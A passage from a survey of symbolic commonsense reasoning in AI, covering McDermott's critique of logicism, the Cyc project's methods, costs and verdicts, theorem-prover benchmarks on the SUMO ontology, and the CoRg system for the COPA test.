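Hayes had assumed that researchers could write down the knowledge first and decide later how programs would use it. McDermott attacked this assumption in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), arguing that it makes sense only if much of everyday thinking is deduction. In that case, what the axioms support depends on what they entail, not on which program uses them, and an author can test the axioms by checking that the expected conclusions follow.

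McDermott thought that little everyday inference is deductive. A car owner who finds an empty parking space concludes that someone stole the car, but the facts do not entail a theft. If the inferences that matter are like this one, entailment does not determine what a reasoner should conclude, and the axioms cannot be tested without a program that uses them. He therefore thought the slow progress since the manifesto was no accident.

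He rejected several defences in advance. Nonmonotonic logic was supposed to extend deduction to plausible conclusions, but the Yale shooting problem had cast doubt on this. Researchers could add axioms about which conclusions are reasonable to draw, but nobody knew what those axioms should be. Any computation could be redescribed as a deduction, but then the claim that thinking is deductive would be trivial.

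The journal *Computational Intelligence* published the article with a series of replies, including Hayes's "A Critique of Pure Treason". One defence of Hayes's programme is that it made only the knowledge-level claim. On this view, the axioms work like the formal definition of a programming language, which determines whether a compiler is correct even if nothing in the compiler resembles the definition. This answers the objection that minds and useful programs are not theorem provers, but it does not answer McDermott's main point. No set of axioms about cars and thieves determines what the owner should believe in the way that a language definition determines the correct output of every program.

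Plausible inference often includes deduction. The event-calculus program for the stolen car hypothesizes that a theft occurred, then deduces that a theft would leave the space empty. It needs axioms about the effects of theft to check the hypothesis this way. But the same check succeeds if the car was towed or a relative borrowed it, and ranking these explanations requires more than deduction, such as knowledge of how often each happens.

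McDermott was therefore right that axioms and entailment are not enough, but that does not make the axioms useless. Everyday physics also suits deduction better than his argument suggests. The sand must stay in the closed can, and no blade can hollow out a block from outside without leaving an opening. But an egg struck on the edge of a bowl only usually cracks, and even a careful cook may break the yolk.

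## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense by hand

The committee that Hayes wanted never met, but the Cyc project spent four decades paying people to write everyday knowledge down as axioms. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat founded it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and turned it into a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Cyc is the closest anyone has come to carrying out McCarthy's plan at full scale, so its results matter more than those of any small theory of eggs or liquids.

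### Lenat's plan

Lenat had already written two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. AM, finished in 1976, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers but later got stuck on trivial arithmetic. Its successor, Eurisko, could invent new rules of thumb as well as concepts, but it stalled too. In *Cyc*, a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu traces the plan to these failures. Lenat decided that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from a vast stock of everyday knowledge, and that a program would need a similar stock before it could learn much on its own.

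Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave a more practical reason. Large programs failed on problems their builders had not foreseen and took too much labour to build. Expert systems, which imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules, were the obvious example. A medical expert system might diagnose measles in a rusty car because the user reported reddish spots, since none of its rules imply that cars don't catch measles.

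According to Liu, the original schedule was for the staff to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988, one of each kind they could distinguish. By 1993 they would reach 30,000, mostly by copying and editing earlier encodings, after about 150 person-years of work in total. The system would then contain enough knowledge to read ordinary text, and people could stop entering knowledge by hand. Once it had read everything, it would run its own experiments.

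Encoding encyclopedia articles turned out to be the wrong approach, because they leave out what everyone knows, and Lenat needed that knowledge. He gave his team two test sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To follow them, a reader has to know that death is permanent, that Wellington was still alive to hear the news, and that a general may mourn an enemy. The team began instead to encode the knowledge that writers assume their readers already have.

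### Finding an axiom and generalizing it

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that Cycorp's staff found such facts by picking passages at random and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "roof" replaces "head", they take it to mean the barn's. They can do this because they know that horses have heads, barns don't, and barns have roofs.

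A person adding "horses have heads" to Cyc first asks how far the statement generalizes. "Animals have heads" is still true by default, although oysters are an exception. The person also looks for related facts that nobody would think to mention. A horse has only one head and keeps it for life, and no two horses share one. The head joins the body at the top of the neck, faces forward, and is about a tenth the size of the body.

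Cycorp wrote software to help authors write axioms. If an author writes that different horses don't share a leg, one program helps replace "horse" with "physical object" and "leg" with "physical part", which gives "different physical objects do not share physical parts". This is usually true, though semi-detached houses share a wall. Generalizing further would be a mistake, because different objects often have the same owner or price. Another tool shows the author any axiom already in Cyc that seems to conflict with the new one.

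One general rule can replace millions of separate facts. To tell Bullwinkle the moose from Mickey Mouse, Cyc needs to know that no moose is a mouse. Stating this separately for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take about 50 million statements. Cycorp instead loaded the biologists' classification of species and added a single rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. McCarthy had made the same argument to Bar-Hillel for using rules instead of stored answers when they discussed the drive to the airport.

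But an author cannot generalize or limit a fact they haven't thought of. Liu retells a story from the early years in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Someone had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but no one had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

### CycL and its contexts

Cyc's first notation resembled a set of forms, in which each concept had slots to fill. This works for simple links between two things, but it cannot distinguish "every Swede has a king" from "every Swede has a mother". First-order logic does so by the order of the quantifiers:

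- ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → King(x, y)): there is one person who is king of every Swede.
- ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x Mother(x, y)): each Swede has a mother, who may differ from one Swede to the next.

By the late 1980s Lenat's team had replaced the forms with a logical language, CycL. In CycL, (genls Person Mammal) means that every person is a mammal, and (isa ?x Buying), where ?x is a variable, means that ?x is an act of buying.

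CycL contains all of first-order logic and goes beyond it in ways that make it a higher-order language. An author can make a statement about relations in general, for example

∀R (Transitive(R) → ∀x ∀y ∀z (R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z))),

where R stands for any relation, such as "is located in" or "is an ancestor of". Cyc had 817 transitive relations by 2016, and one axiom of this kind can cover all of them. CycL also allows one sentence inside another, as in "the curators hope that the police believe that the thief is still in Paris". Lenat and Marcus argue that people say such things constantly, so a system limited to a simpler logic would be speaking "baby-talk". As with circumscription, the price is that no complete prover can exist, and fast ones are hard to build.

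Every assertion in Cyc belongs to a context, which Cycorp calls a microtheory. The assertions in a context share assumptions, so each one doesn't have to repeat them. In the context for the year 2023, for example, no axiom needs to begin with "in 2023". Contexts also let Cyc hold assertions that would contradict each other in a single set of axioms. Its *Star Wars* context can list several Jedi while its real-world context includes the assertion that there are none. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and it could construct others by combining them.

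The difficulty comes when a question involves more than one context. If P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another, somebody has to write rules about the contexts in which Cyc may conclude Q. When people watch a film, they keep most of their ordinary knowledge, such as that a person who falls off a roof gets hurt, and drop whatever the film contradicts, all without a list. Whoever adds an axiom to Cyc also has to decide where it belongs. Liu quotes a 2010 finding by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran that even a trained ontologist could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory.

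### Why the parent is smiling

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step, and ask whether the person is smiling. They call the person p, the daughter d and the event e. The situation in logical notation, slightly shortened, is

Person(p) ∧ daughter(p, d) ∧ sees(p, e) ∧ action(e, Walking) ∧ performer(e, d),

together with a clause stating that there was no earlier event in which d walked. Because the walk has its own name, e, an author can add where or when it took place without redefining any predicate. Six common-sense axioms connect the situation to the question:

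- **A1.** Parents love their children.
- **A2.** People are happy to find out about a significant accomplishment by a person they love.
- **A3.** People smile when they are happy about something.
- **A4.** For a person, a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- **A5.** Anyone who sees an event knows who is performing it and what the action is.
- **A6.** Daughters are children of their parents.

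As with the wet chair, the proof starts from the opposite assumption, here that p is not smiling during e. Lenat and Marcus give the first two steps and mention about half a dozen more, which would run roughly as follows:

1. People love their daughters (A1 and A6).
2. p loves d (step 1 and the situation).
3. p knows that d is walking (A5 and the situation).
4. d's walk is a significant accomplishment (A4 and the situation, since she has never walked before).
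5. p is happy (A2 and steps 2 to 4).
6. p is smiling (A3 and step 5), which contradicts the assumption.

The example is persuasive, but the proof has two gaps. The first is in step 5. A2 requires the parent to find out about the accomplishment, but under A5 the parent learns only that the daughter is walking. The description of the situation includes the fact that she has never walked before, but none of the six axioms implies that the parent knows this. A father who wrongly believed that his daughter had walked at nursery the day before might not be especially moved. The second gap is that A4 applies to people, and the situation doesn't include the fact that d is a person, so the proof also needs an axiom for that. Lenat and Marcus print only A1 in logical form, and the full versions of the others may close both gaps. Still, the gaps show how easily a reader can supply a missing premise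 without noticing.

All six axioms are default rules that allow exceptions, such as parents who are too tired or anxious to smile. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result an argument and put "theorem proving" in quotation marks. The argument gets weaker with each default it depends on.

When arguments conflict, Cyc collects those for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard from Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but according to Lenat and Marcus most people in Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred speaks Basque. It prefers the more specific rule, as McCarthy did with penguins. Cyc also prefers, for example, recent arguments to stale ones and experts' arguments to novices', but these preferences are only rules of thumb and can conflict too.

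### One language and a thousand reasoners

In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. The proof above used six axioms, all relevant, whereas Cyc has tens of millions. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from all of Cyc's axioms could produce tens of billions of conclusions.

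For years the team looked for one fast method of reasoning with everything CycL can express. Lenat and Marcus call this a trap, because such a method probably doesn't exist. The team instead separated what the system knows (the "epistemological problem") from how it can reason efficiently (the "heuristic problem"). McCarthy and Hayes had divided intelligence the same way in 1969. People write each fact once, in CycL, and the program also stores it in any other forms its specialized reasoners need. Each reasoner handles one type of question much faster than a general prover could. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

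One of them deals with transitive relations. To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a prover would have to link Austin to Texas, Texas to the United States, and so on through North America, the Earth and the solar system. Cyc works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, called the transitive closure of the relation. These seven places have six direct links between them, and the closure contains 21 pairs, including Austin and the Milky Way, so Cyc can look up the answer. A lookup also shows immediately when a pair is missing, whereas a prover would have to search for a chain that doesn't exist. Cyc's developers still write only the general rule, as McCarthy had recommended, but the program uses extra storage to answer faster.

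Other reasoners are narrower. One solves systems of linear equations, another applies the quadratic formula, and a third balances chemical equations. Cyc offers each problem to all of them and runs the most efficient one that can make progress. If this leaves a simpler problem, the process starts again, until Cyc has an answer or reaches its time limit. When Cyc is too slow in a new application, the staff show its chain of reasoning to experts, ask how they avoid so many steps, and often turn the answer into another reasoner. This is sensible engineering, but it means people have to add Cyc's speed one piece at a time, as they do its knowledge.

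### Switching off the theorem prover

Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any question. The prover was so slow that Cyc used it only when every other reasoner had failed. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat disclosed that it had timed out on every one of more than a million queries in a row. Older records showed the same pattern going back decades. He wrote that the team had "quietly" switched the prover off about ten years earlier, and that the only effect anyone noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

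The general-purpose prover contributed nothing on the largest knowledge base anyone has written by hand. This counts heavily against the strongest of the three positions Davis distinguishes, that a general-purpose prover working on a knowledge base accounts for much of intelligent behaviour.

The figure is weaker evidence against provers in general. This one received only the questions that all the faster reasoners had failed to answer, and it had to search millions of axioms in a very expressive language under a time limit that Lenat does not give. Some of the questions may have had no answer in the knowledge base, in which case no prover could have found one. Cyc's remaining reasoners still use deduction, chaining rules together, and Lenat and Marcus report that these reasoners often produce arguments a hundred steps long within seconds.

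### Learning where to search

Even with its specialized reasoners, Cyc could spend time on absurd inferences. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) describes a query about which events are parts of a birthday party. Cyc works backwards from a query, finding rules whose conclusions match it and replacing it with the conditions of those rules. One matching rule, from physics, was about photon absorption, so Cyc checked whether a birthday party was a case of photon absorption. No axiom ruled this out in advance, because a party and an absorption are both events.

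Sharma and colleagues developed two remedies that use machine learning. The first learns which kinds of things each rule tends to work for. For example, a rule about the location of things had succeeded for the University of Minnesota in Minneapolis and for a baseball stadium in Anaheim. From 1,900 such successes, their program learned that the rule suits buildings and similar objects in cities and regions. If someone then asks what is inside a certain leaf cell, Cyc leaves this rule until late but doesn't discard it, so it can still find an unexpected proof if it has time.

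The second remedy is to estimate how many answers a subquestion will yield before Cyc works on it. The program learned to do this from 2.5 million subquestions, using features such as how many steps Cyc had already taken and what it found by exploring a path at random. Ten features predicted the results about as well as all 45. The probability of success was 0.94 for subquestions with one condition and 0.009 for those with two.

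Sharma and colleagues tested the remedies together on queries that Cycorp's staff had stored in Cyc. They left out the easiest queries and allowed five minutes for each of the others.

| Queries | Number | Answered before | Answered after | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 | 0.8 |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 | 6.8 |

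Without the new methods, Cyc answered only about a quarter of the queries in the group that included common sense, though in many cases it evidently had the axioms it needed. Cyc's best method for finding the relevant facts, which Bar-Hillel had asked about, was statistical and worked well.

The results do not measure how much of common sense Cyc covered. Knowledge engineers and programmers had written the queries for particular projects or to test how well Cyc answered questions, not as a sample of everyday knowledge. The training data came from the same stock of stored queries. The table also counts only answered queries, and Sharma and colleagues do not report how many of the answers were right.

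### Size, cost and a verdict of failure

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million axioms. By 2016 Cyc had 21.7 million assertions. Liu puts the final figures at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The cost is the least certain of these figures. Liu found a total of $60 million up to 2002, while Cycorp claims on its website that $100 million went into research and development in the first decade alone.

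These numbers allow a rough check on Lenat's central prediction, that Cyc would begin to learn by reading. If it had, each year of human work should have yielded far more axioms than before. The rate was about 10,000 axioms per person-year in 1995 and averaged about 15,000 from then on. Liu finds that the cost per assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but suggests this was because a client's written business rules are easier to formalize than common sense.

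It is also unclear what kinds of assertions Cyc contains. Lenat and Marcus write that almost all of them are general rules of thumb. Sharma and colleagues report that when Cyc worked backwards from a query, it used by default about 124,000 if-then rules and just under a million statements that one kind of thing is a subset of another. Many of the remaining 20 million or so assertions may express general knowledge in other forms, but few outsiders have been able to examine them.

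Lenat's forecasts for Cyc kept changing. In 1990 he expected it to be ready to learn for itself by 1995. In 2001 he expected it to have 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public. By 2016 he described it as essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was bringing Cyc to market. One customer, the Cleveland Clinic, wanted doctors to be able to type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and see the reasoning behind each match.

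Liu concludes that the project failed. Nine years after Lenat declared Cyc done, it still showed no sign of being able to learn by reading. It had never produced results on a public benchmark. Its known commercial uses, such as connecting databases and answering queries about patients or terrorists, resembled services that Oracle and IBM sold without a theory of common sense. Cyc's list of possible attacks on the Hoover Dam included a school of a thousand dolphins carrying explosives, although the dam stands in a desert.

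Cycorp's secrecy also made Cyc harder to assess. The company released a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. A larger version for researchers disappeared around 2019, and much of the public documentation was gone by 2016. In 2015, Davis and Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do, and that there were few published examples of it reasoning about everyday matters.

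Liu writes as a hostile critic, but the verdict seems right by the standard Lenat set himself, which was a system that would go on to educate itself. The missing benchmark results are weaker evidence, since a company can do useful work it never publishes. But Cycorp had customers to win and critics to answer for thirty years, and a good score on a public test would have helped with both. Because of Cycorp's secrecy, outsiders can't tell how much of the trouble came from missing axioms, slow search, or translating English into CycL, and each would have different implications for the next attempt.

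### Lenat and Marcus's defence

Marcus, who had co-written the 2015 complaint, joined Lenat in 2023 to argue that Cyc had something to offer language models. Their paper appeared about a month before Lenat died. They concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that its grasp of English is far behind ChatGPT's, and that it is often too slow for conversation.

Their main argument is that language models learn from what people write, and people don't write down what everyone knows. Almost nobody has written that people believe cats can breathe. When they asked ChatGPT whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it got the answer wrong. It also told them that Romeo commits suicide, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They suggest that Cyc could generate millions of obvious truths for language models to train on, or check a model's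 statements and reject the false ones. Cyc can also print every step and source behind an answer, which matters in medicine.

The first part of this amounts to a prediction that models trained on text would stay weak on unstated facts. GPT-4's full marks on the common-sense questions of Hendrycks and colleagues count against it. A model can apparently learn a great deal that no single sentence states. Lenat and Marcus also barely tested the combinations they proposed. Their only test was to ask GPT-3, an older language model, to translate a question into CycL, and it produced a nonsensical formula in which a date touches a blue object.

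The argument about explanation is stronger. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc received statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious, and looked for a chain of causes that could account for each. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis. It implied that the patient should also have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, a prediction that the correlation alone could not provide and that researchers could check in the records. Knowing both ends of the chain made the search far faster than asking Cyc to propose causes unprompted. But the knowledge involved was specialist biology, which is easier to find in writing than common sense.

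### Cycorp today and a proposal for an open successor

Cycorp still exists, though little recent information about it is public. Its website describes a team in Austin that offers machine reasoning, and an undated Cycorp page still lists Lenat as chief executive. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (September 2025) that the project was continuing.

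Lifschitz, Morgenstern and 30 co-authors want to replace Cyc with an open alternative. Their paper came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. They argue that Cyc's restrictive licence kept it out of most AI systems, and that OpenCyc contained too little to make up for this. They propose a public collection of knowledge modules, run by a non-profit foundation, that engineers could install as easily as any other software. Each module would serve a specific task, such as planning for a household robot or checking factual claims, and would record where its knowledge came from. Language models would draft much of the content, and people would check it.

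The arguments for needing such a collection vary in strength. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that robotics teams now rewrite the same everyday knowledge for each project, which wastes effort. They also argue that people easily beat chatbots at arithmetic because people learn rules, but people no longer easily beat the best models.

Having machines draft axioms could remove the labor that held Cyc back, since a person can check an axiom faster than think of one. Openness would at least let outsiders find out what the axioms can do. But when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output usually fell because the work became less coherent. Volunteers scattered across universities and companies would find it even harder to keep the work coherent. Chaudhri and colleagues would let contributors use several logical languages and concentrate on making the modules work together, but they acknowledge that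 there is still no easy way to translate knowledge between such languages.

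## Theorem provers tested on the SUMO ontology

Anyone can download SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, so when a prover using it fails to answer a question, outsiders can find out whether an axiom was missing or the prover ran out of time. They cannot do this with Cyc. An upper ontology defines very general kinds of things, such as objects, processes and agents, and more specialized ontologies build on it. SUMO grew out of a working group of engineers at the IEEE, a professional association, that wanted a common standard. Including its specialized ontologies on subjects such as food and weather, SUMO has about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, compared with Cyc's roughly 30 million assertions.

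### What gets lost in first-order logic

SUMO's authors write it in a language that goes beyond first-order logic, so first-order provers such as Vampire and its rival E need a translation. Pease and Sutcliffe (2007), in *First Order Reasoning on a Large Ontology*, described an early one. Brown, Pease and Urban (2023), in *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory*, give examples of what such translations lose:

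- **Relations with any number of arguments.** One SUMO axiom divides words into nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and particles, which gives the relation "partition" six arguments. A general axiom covers partitions of any size. The translation replaces it with separate axioms for each size up to some limit, and if the limit is five, the prover can infer nothing from it about parts of speech.
- **Statements about relations.** In SUMO, nothing can use itself. So if somebody employs themselves, employing cannot be a kind of using. To prove this, a prover has to suppose that "employs" is a subrelation of "uses" and derive a contradiction. The translation covers only the subrelations already listed in SUMO, such as "son" under "parent", so the prover cannot try out a new one.
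- **Classes defined by a description.** If something belongs to the class of Earth-like planets, it is a planet. An earlier translation dropped the assumption containing the description, which left the prover without the premise it needed.
- **Belief, obligation and possibility.** Even the richer translation by Brown and colleagues leaves these out, so it could not express that the Louvre's curators hope to recover the Mona Lisa.

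Adimen-SUMO, a first-order version from the University of the Basque Country, translates about 88% of SUMO's core and leaves out the specialized ontologies. Its developers used provers to debug the axioms. *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet* (Álvez, Lucio and Rigau, 2017) reports that they had corrected more than 100 of them by the 2017 version. That version has 7,437 axioms. Most of SUMO's individual objects are in the parts left out, so the developers added an axiom that every class has at least one member.

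These repairs allowed provers to prove many more statements. Álvez and colleagues tested one version of Vampire on the same 4,969 supposedly true statements with three sets of axioms. It proved 170 from the older translation, 325 from the first release of Adimen-SUMO and 1,117 from the 2017 version.

### Questions from a dictionary

The Basque team generated its test questions from WordNet because writing thousands by hand would take too long. WordNet is a dictionary database that groups words into 117,659 sets of synonyms, one for each meaning. It records relations between these meanings, for example that one is a kind of another or that two are opposites. An existing mapping links each meaning to a SUMO term that is equivalent or more general. If the term belonged to a specialized ontology, the team substituted a broader term from the core, so "frying" became a kind of cooking.

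A program turns each WordNet relation into a formula in SUMO's vocabulary. The provers then try to prove both the formula and its negation. If they prove either one, the problem counts as solved. If they prove neither, the axioms may not imply either one, or the search may have stopped before finding a proof.

In Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau (2019), in *Commonsense Reasoning Using WordNet and SUMO*, one example is that smoking is a kind of breathing, which is true according to WordNet. The formula is

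∀x (Smoking(x) → Breathing(x)).

The provers proved its negation, which follows in three steps:

1. Every class has a member, so there is at least one act of smoking. Call it s.
2. In SUMO, smoking and breathing are disjoint classes, so s is not an act of breathing.
3. Therefore not every act of smoking is an act of breathing.

SUMO's axiom rules out a single event that is both breathing and smoking. Álvez and colleagues conclude that, according to SUMO, nobody can breathe and smoke at the same time, but the axiom allows someone to do both as two separate events, just as people can walk and talk at once. WordNet's classification is also defensible if drawing on a cigarette counts as inhaling. The proof is correct, but it does not show whether SUMO or WordNet is right.

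WordNet and SUMO also classify clouds differently. WordNet defines a cloud as a visible collection of particles or gases but classifies it as a physical phenomenon, which the mapping links to SUMO's natural processes. In SUMO a cloud is a substance, and no substance is a process. The provers therefore refute the claim that clouds are natural processes. The English word "phenomenon" covers both things and events, which SUMO separates.

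### Missing knowledge and failed search

The full benchmark has 16,972 problems. Álvez and colleagues drew a random 1% of them, 169 problems, and examined each by hand.

| Type of question | In benchmark | In sample | Proved true | Proved false | Unsolved | Wrong mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thing is a kind of another | 11,552 | 110 | 53 | 17 | 40 | 26 |
| Two things are opposites | 3,455 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 26 |
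| Agent, instrument or result of an action | 1,965 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 6 |
| Total | 16,972 | 169 | 65 | 17 | 87 | 58 |

The provers solved 82 problems, just under half, and Álvez and colleagues found no false axiom in any of the proofs. But 22 of these problems had a wrong mapping, so a right answer could be luck. For example, the mapping links "electrical discharge" to SUMO's term for giving off or absorbing radiation. The provers still confirmed that atmospheric electricity is a kind of electrical discharge, because SUMO also places lightning under that term.

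Wrong mappings affected 58 of the 169 problems. The mapping was worst for adjectives because it often links them to processes instead of attributes. For example, it maps "homemade" to the act of making.

Of the 87 unsolved problems, 36 had a wrong mapping, and Álvez and colleagues did not analyse them further. For the other 51, they checked by hand whether the axioms entailed an answer. In 45 cases the axioms lacked the necessary knowledge. In the remaining 6 the axioms were sufficient, but the provers ran out of time or memory. One of these 6 was whether male and female are opposites. The team's earlier check of 75 problems had a similar result, in which 22 failures came from missing knowledge and 3 came from the proof search.

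By this count, the provers solved 82 of the 88 problems that the axioms could settle, or 93%. Without the wrongly mapped problems, the figure is 60 of 66, or 91%. Both percentages may be too high, because a person searching by hand can overlook a long proof. The sample is also small. If search caused 6 of the 51 failures, its share of failures across the whole benchmark could plausibly be from about 5% to 23%. Still, missing knowledge was clearly the more common cause.

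The result also depends on the choice of prover. In the 2017 tests, five provers between them proved 1,666 of the 4,969 supposedly true statements. A 2012 version of Vampire proved 1,556 of them and a 2016 version only 1,126. E proved 499, missing 70% of the 1,666 known to be provable.

Search was a bigger obstacle for Cyc than missing knowledge, since Cyc answered far more of its stored queries after Sharma and colleagues improved its search. Cyc's staff had written many of those queries for their own projects, so Cyc was more likely to contain the axioms needed to answer them. It also had to search more than a million axioms, while Adimen-SUMO has fewer than ten thousand. Adding the knowledge that SUMO lacks could therefore make search a bigger obstacle than it was in this test.

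### How hard the questions are

About two thirds of the questions ask whether one thing is a kind of another. Most of these are weaker than they sound, because when the mapping links a word to a more general SUMO term, the program reduces the question to whether some members of one class belong to another. "Drinking water is a beverage" becomes "some water is a beverage". In the 2017 tests, successful proofs of supposedly true statements used 13 axioms on average. No question describes a situation and asks what would happen next, as the variants of the egg problem do.

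Some of the questions are also wrong. WordNet lists the noun "machine" as the instrument of the verb "to machine", and the mapping links the verb to making in general. The resulting formula states that every machine is the instrument of some act of making:

∀y (Machine(y) → ∃x (Making(x) ∧ Instrument(x, y))).

A washing machine makes nothing, so a good ontology should not entail the formula. Álvez and colleagues count this as one of 45 cases of missing knowledge, so at least one of those cases is misclassified.

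Real gaps are easy to find, though. The 2017 paper notes that no axiom makes birth and death disjoint. The axioms also do not settle whether a sandwich is a kind of sentient agent.

### Assuming that the ontology is complete

Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau (2020), in *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies*, tried to fill such gaps automatically. They found that for almost 30% of the possible pairs of classes, it might be impossible to infer from Adimen-SUMO whether the two overlap.

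The researchers first assumed that SUMO's lists of subclasses were complete. For example, SUMO lists red and white blood cells as the direct subclasses of blood cells, so they added an axiom that any other subclass must fall under one of those two. They then made two versions of the ontology to handle pairs of classes whose overlap was still unsettled. In one version, all these pairs are disjoint, and in the other, they overlap except where that would cause a contradiction. Vampire had five minutes to try to prove each formula and another five for its negation.

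| | Original | Unsettled pairs disjoint | Unsettled pairs overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, out of 14,324 | 7,285 (51%) | 9,781 (68%) | 9,498 (66%) |
| "Drinking water is a beverage" | unsolved | false | true |

These gains are weak evidence of common sense. When unsettled classes were assumed to be disjoint, Vampire answered 3,136 questions that it could not answer before, but 2,724 of those answers contradicted WordNet. When the classes were assumed to overlap, nearly all the new answers agreed with WordNet. But many of the questions are only about whether two classes share a member, so the assumption supplies the answer. The assumption also leads to wrong answers about opposites, since it implies that melting and freezing can be the same event.

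The paper reports an improvement of more than 50%, but this counts every question solved by either of two versions of the ontology whose assumptions contradict each other. The best single version solved 34% more questions than the original.

Álvez and colleagues suggest using WordNet to decide which classes overlap. This could be a good way to complete the ontology, but they would then need a different source of questions to test it. With the extra axioms, Vampire also failed to settle several hundred questions that it had settled with the original ontology, mainly because it ran out of time.

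### Richer logic and language models

Brown and colleagues tried to recover what the first-order translations lose. They translated a larger part of SUMO into higher-order set theory. They then proved 23 test questions, some slightly modified, in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs people write. They split these proofs into 4,880 goals of varying size and gave five automatic provers only the axioms each proof needed. With a minute for each goal, the best prover, Zipperposition, proved 77% of the goals, and the weakest proved 40%.

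For most of the questions, however, no prover could find the whole proof by itself. Even the proof that 3 × 4 = 12 produced 100 goals, of which Zipperposition proved 76. Here the axioms were sufficient and somebody had already picked out the relevant ones, so the difficulty lay in searching for the proof. In July 2026, SUMO's *What's New* page announced SUPr, a prover optimized for SUMO.

SUMO's developers have also begun to use language models to write the formulas. In *Cross-validation of Answers with SUMO and GPT* (2023), Lupu, Groza and Pease trained a version of GPT-3 on 418 examples to translate English claims into SUMO's language. The model translated 76 of 83 new examples correctly. Vampire then tried to prove each claim and, if that failed, its negation. The system labelled the claim true, false or unknown accordingly.

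To test the system on claims about diet, Lupu and colleagues had to add their own food ontology. It contains an axiom that fruit and vegetables are healthy, so the proof that vegetables are healthy is very short. The system labelled "Some lipids are unhealthy" false, although trans fats are unhealthy lipids. Either an axiom or the translation must have been wrong, and a prover cannot detect such a mistake if the formulas are consistent.

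In *Formalizing Natural Language*, Thompson, Pease and colleagues train a system to translate sentences into logical formulas, using about 12 million sentence-formula pairs. A program generates each pair by filling a template with SUMO terms, so nobody has to translate the sentences by hand. The system is meant to turn policy documents into axioms and add them to SUMO, after which Vampire looks for contradictions. This check could catch a new axiom that clouds are processes, which conflicts with SUMO's classification of them as substances, but it would miss an axiom that sandwiches can reason if nothing in SUMO rules that out.

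## CoRg and GK: theorem provers answering everyday questions

The SUMO test questions were already formulas, and none were about the cause of a described situation. The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a test from 2011, has 1,000 problems in plain English, 500 for training and 500 for testing. Each gives a premise and two alternatives. The solver must choose the likelier cause in half the problems and the likelier result in the other half, and guessing gets 50% right. In the first problem, the premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the possible causes are that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut.

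Neither answer follows from the premise. A body can also cast a shadow by moonlight or under a street lamp, so a prover with true axioms could not deduce that the sun was rising. Researchers at two German universities, Koblenz-Landau and Harz, therefore used the prover in their CoRg project (short for Cognitive Reasoning) only to derive some consequences of each sentence. A neural network then compared those consequences.

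### From a sentence to a list of words

Schon, Siebert and Stolzenburg (2019), in *Using ConceptNet to Teach Common Sense to an Automated Theorem Prover*, follow the shadow question through the system. A program called KnEWS first turns the premise and the two answers into formulas. For "The sun was rising" it produces

∃A (sun(A) ∧ ∃B (r1Actor(B, A) ∧ rise(B))),

or "there is a sun A and a rising B, and A is what does B". The tense has disappeared.

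CoRg then adds background axioms from WordNet, such as the rule that every pond is a lake, and from Adimen-SUMO. It passes each sentence separately to the prover Hyper, with the axioms chosen for that sentence.

Hyper builds a tree in which each branch is one way of making the formulas true. A branch splits when an axiom allows several alternatives, and Hyper closes any branch that contains a contradiction. If every branch closes, Hyper has found a proof. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon, 2020) gives the example of a dog chewing on a bone. In one branch the bone is a plant, which an axiom rules out. The branch that stays open contains the facts that the dog is a carnivore, that its chewing is eating, and that the bone is dog food.

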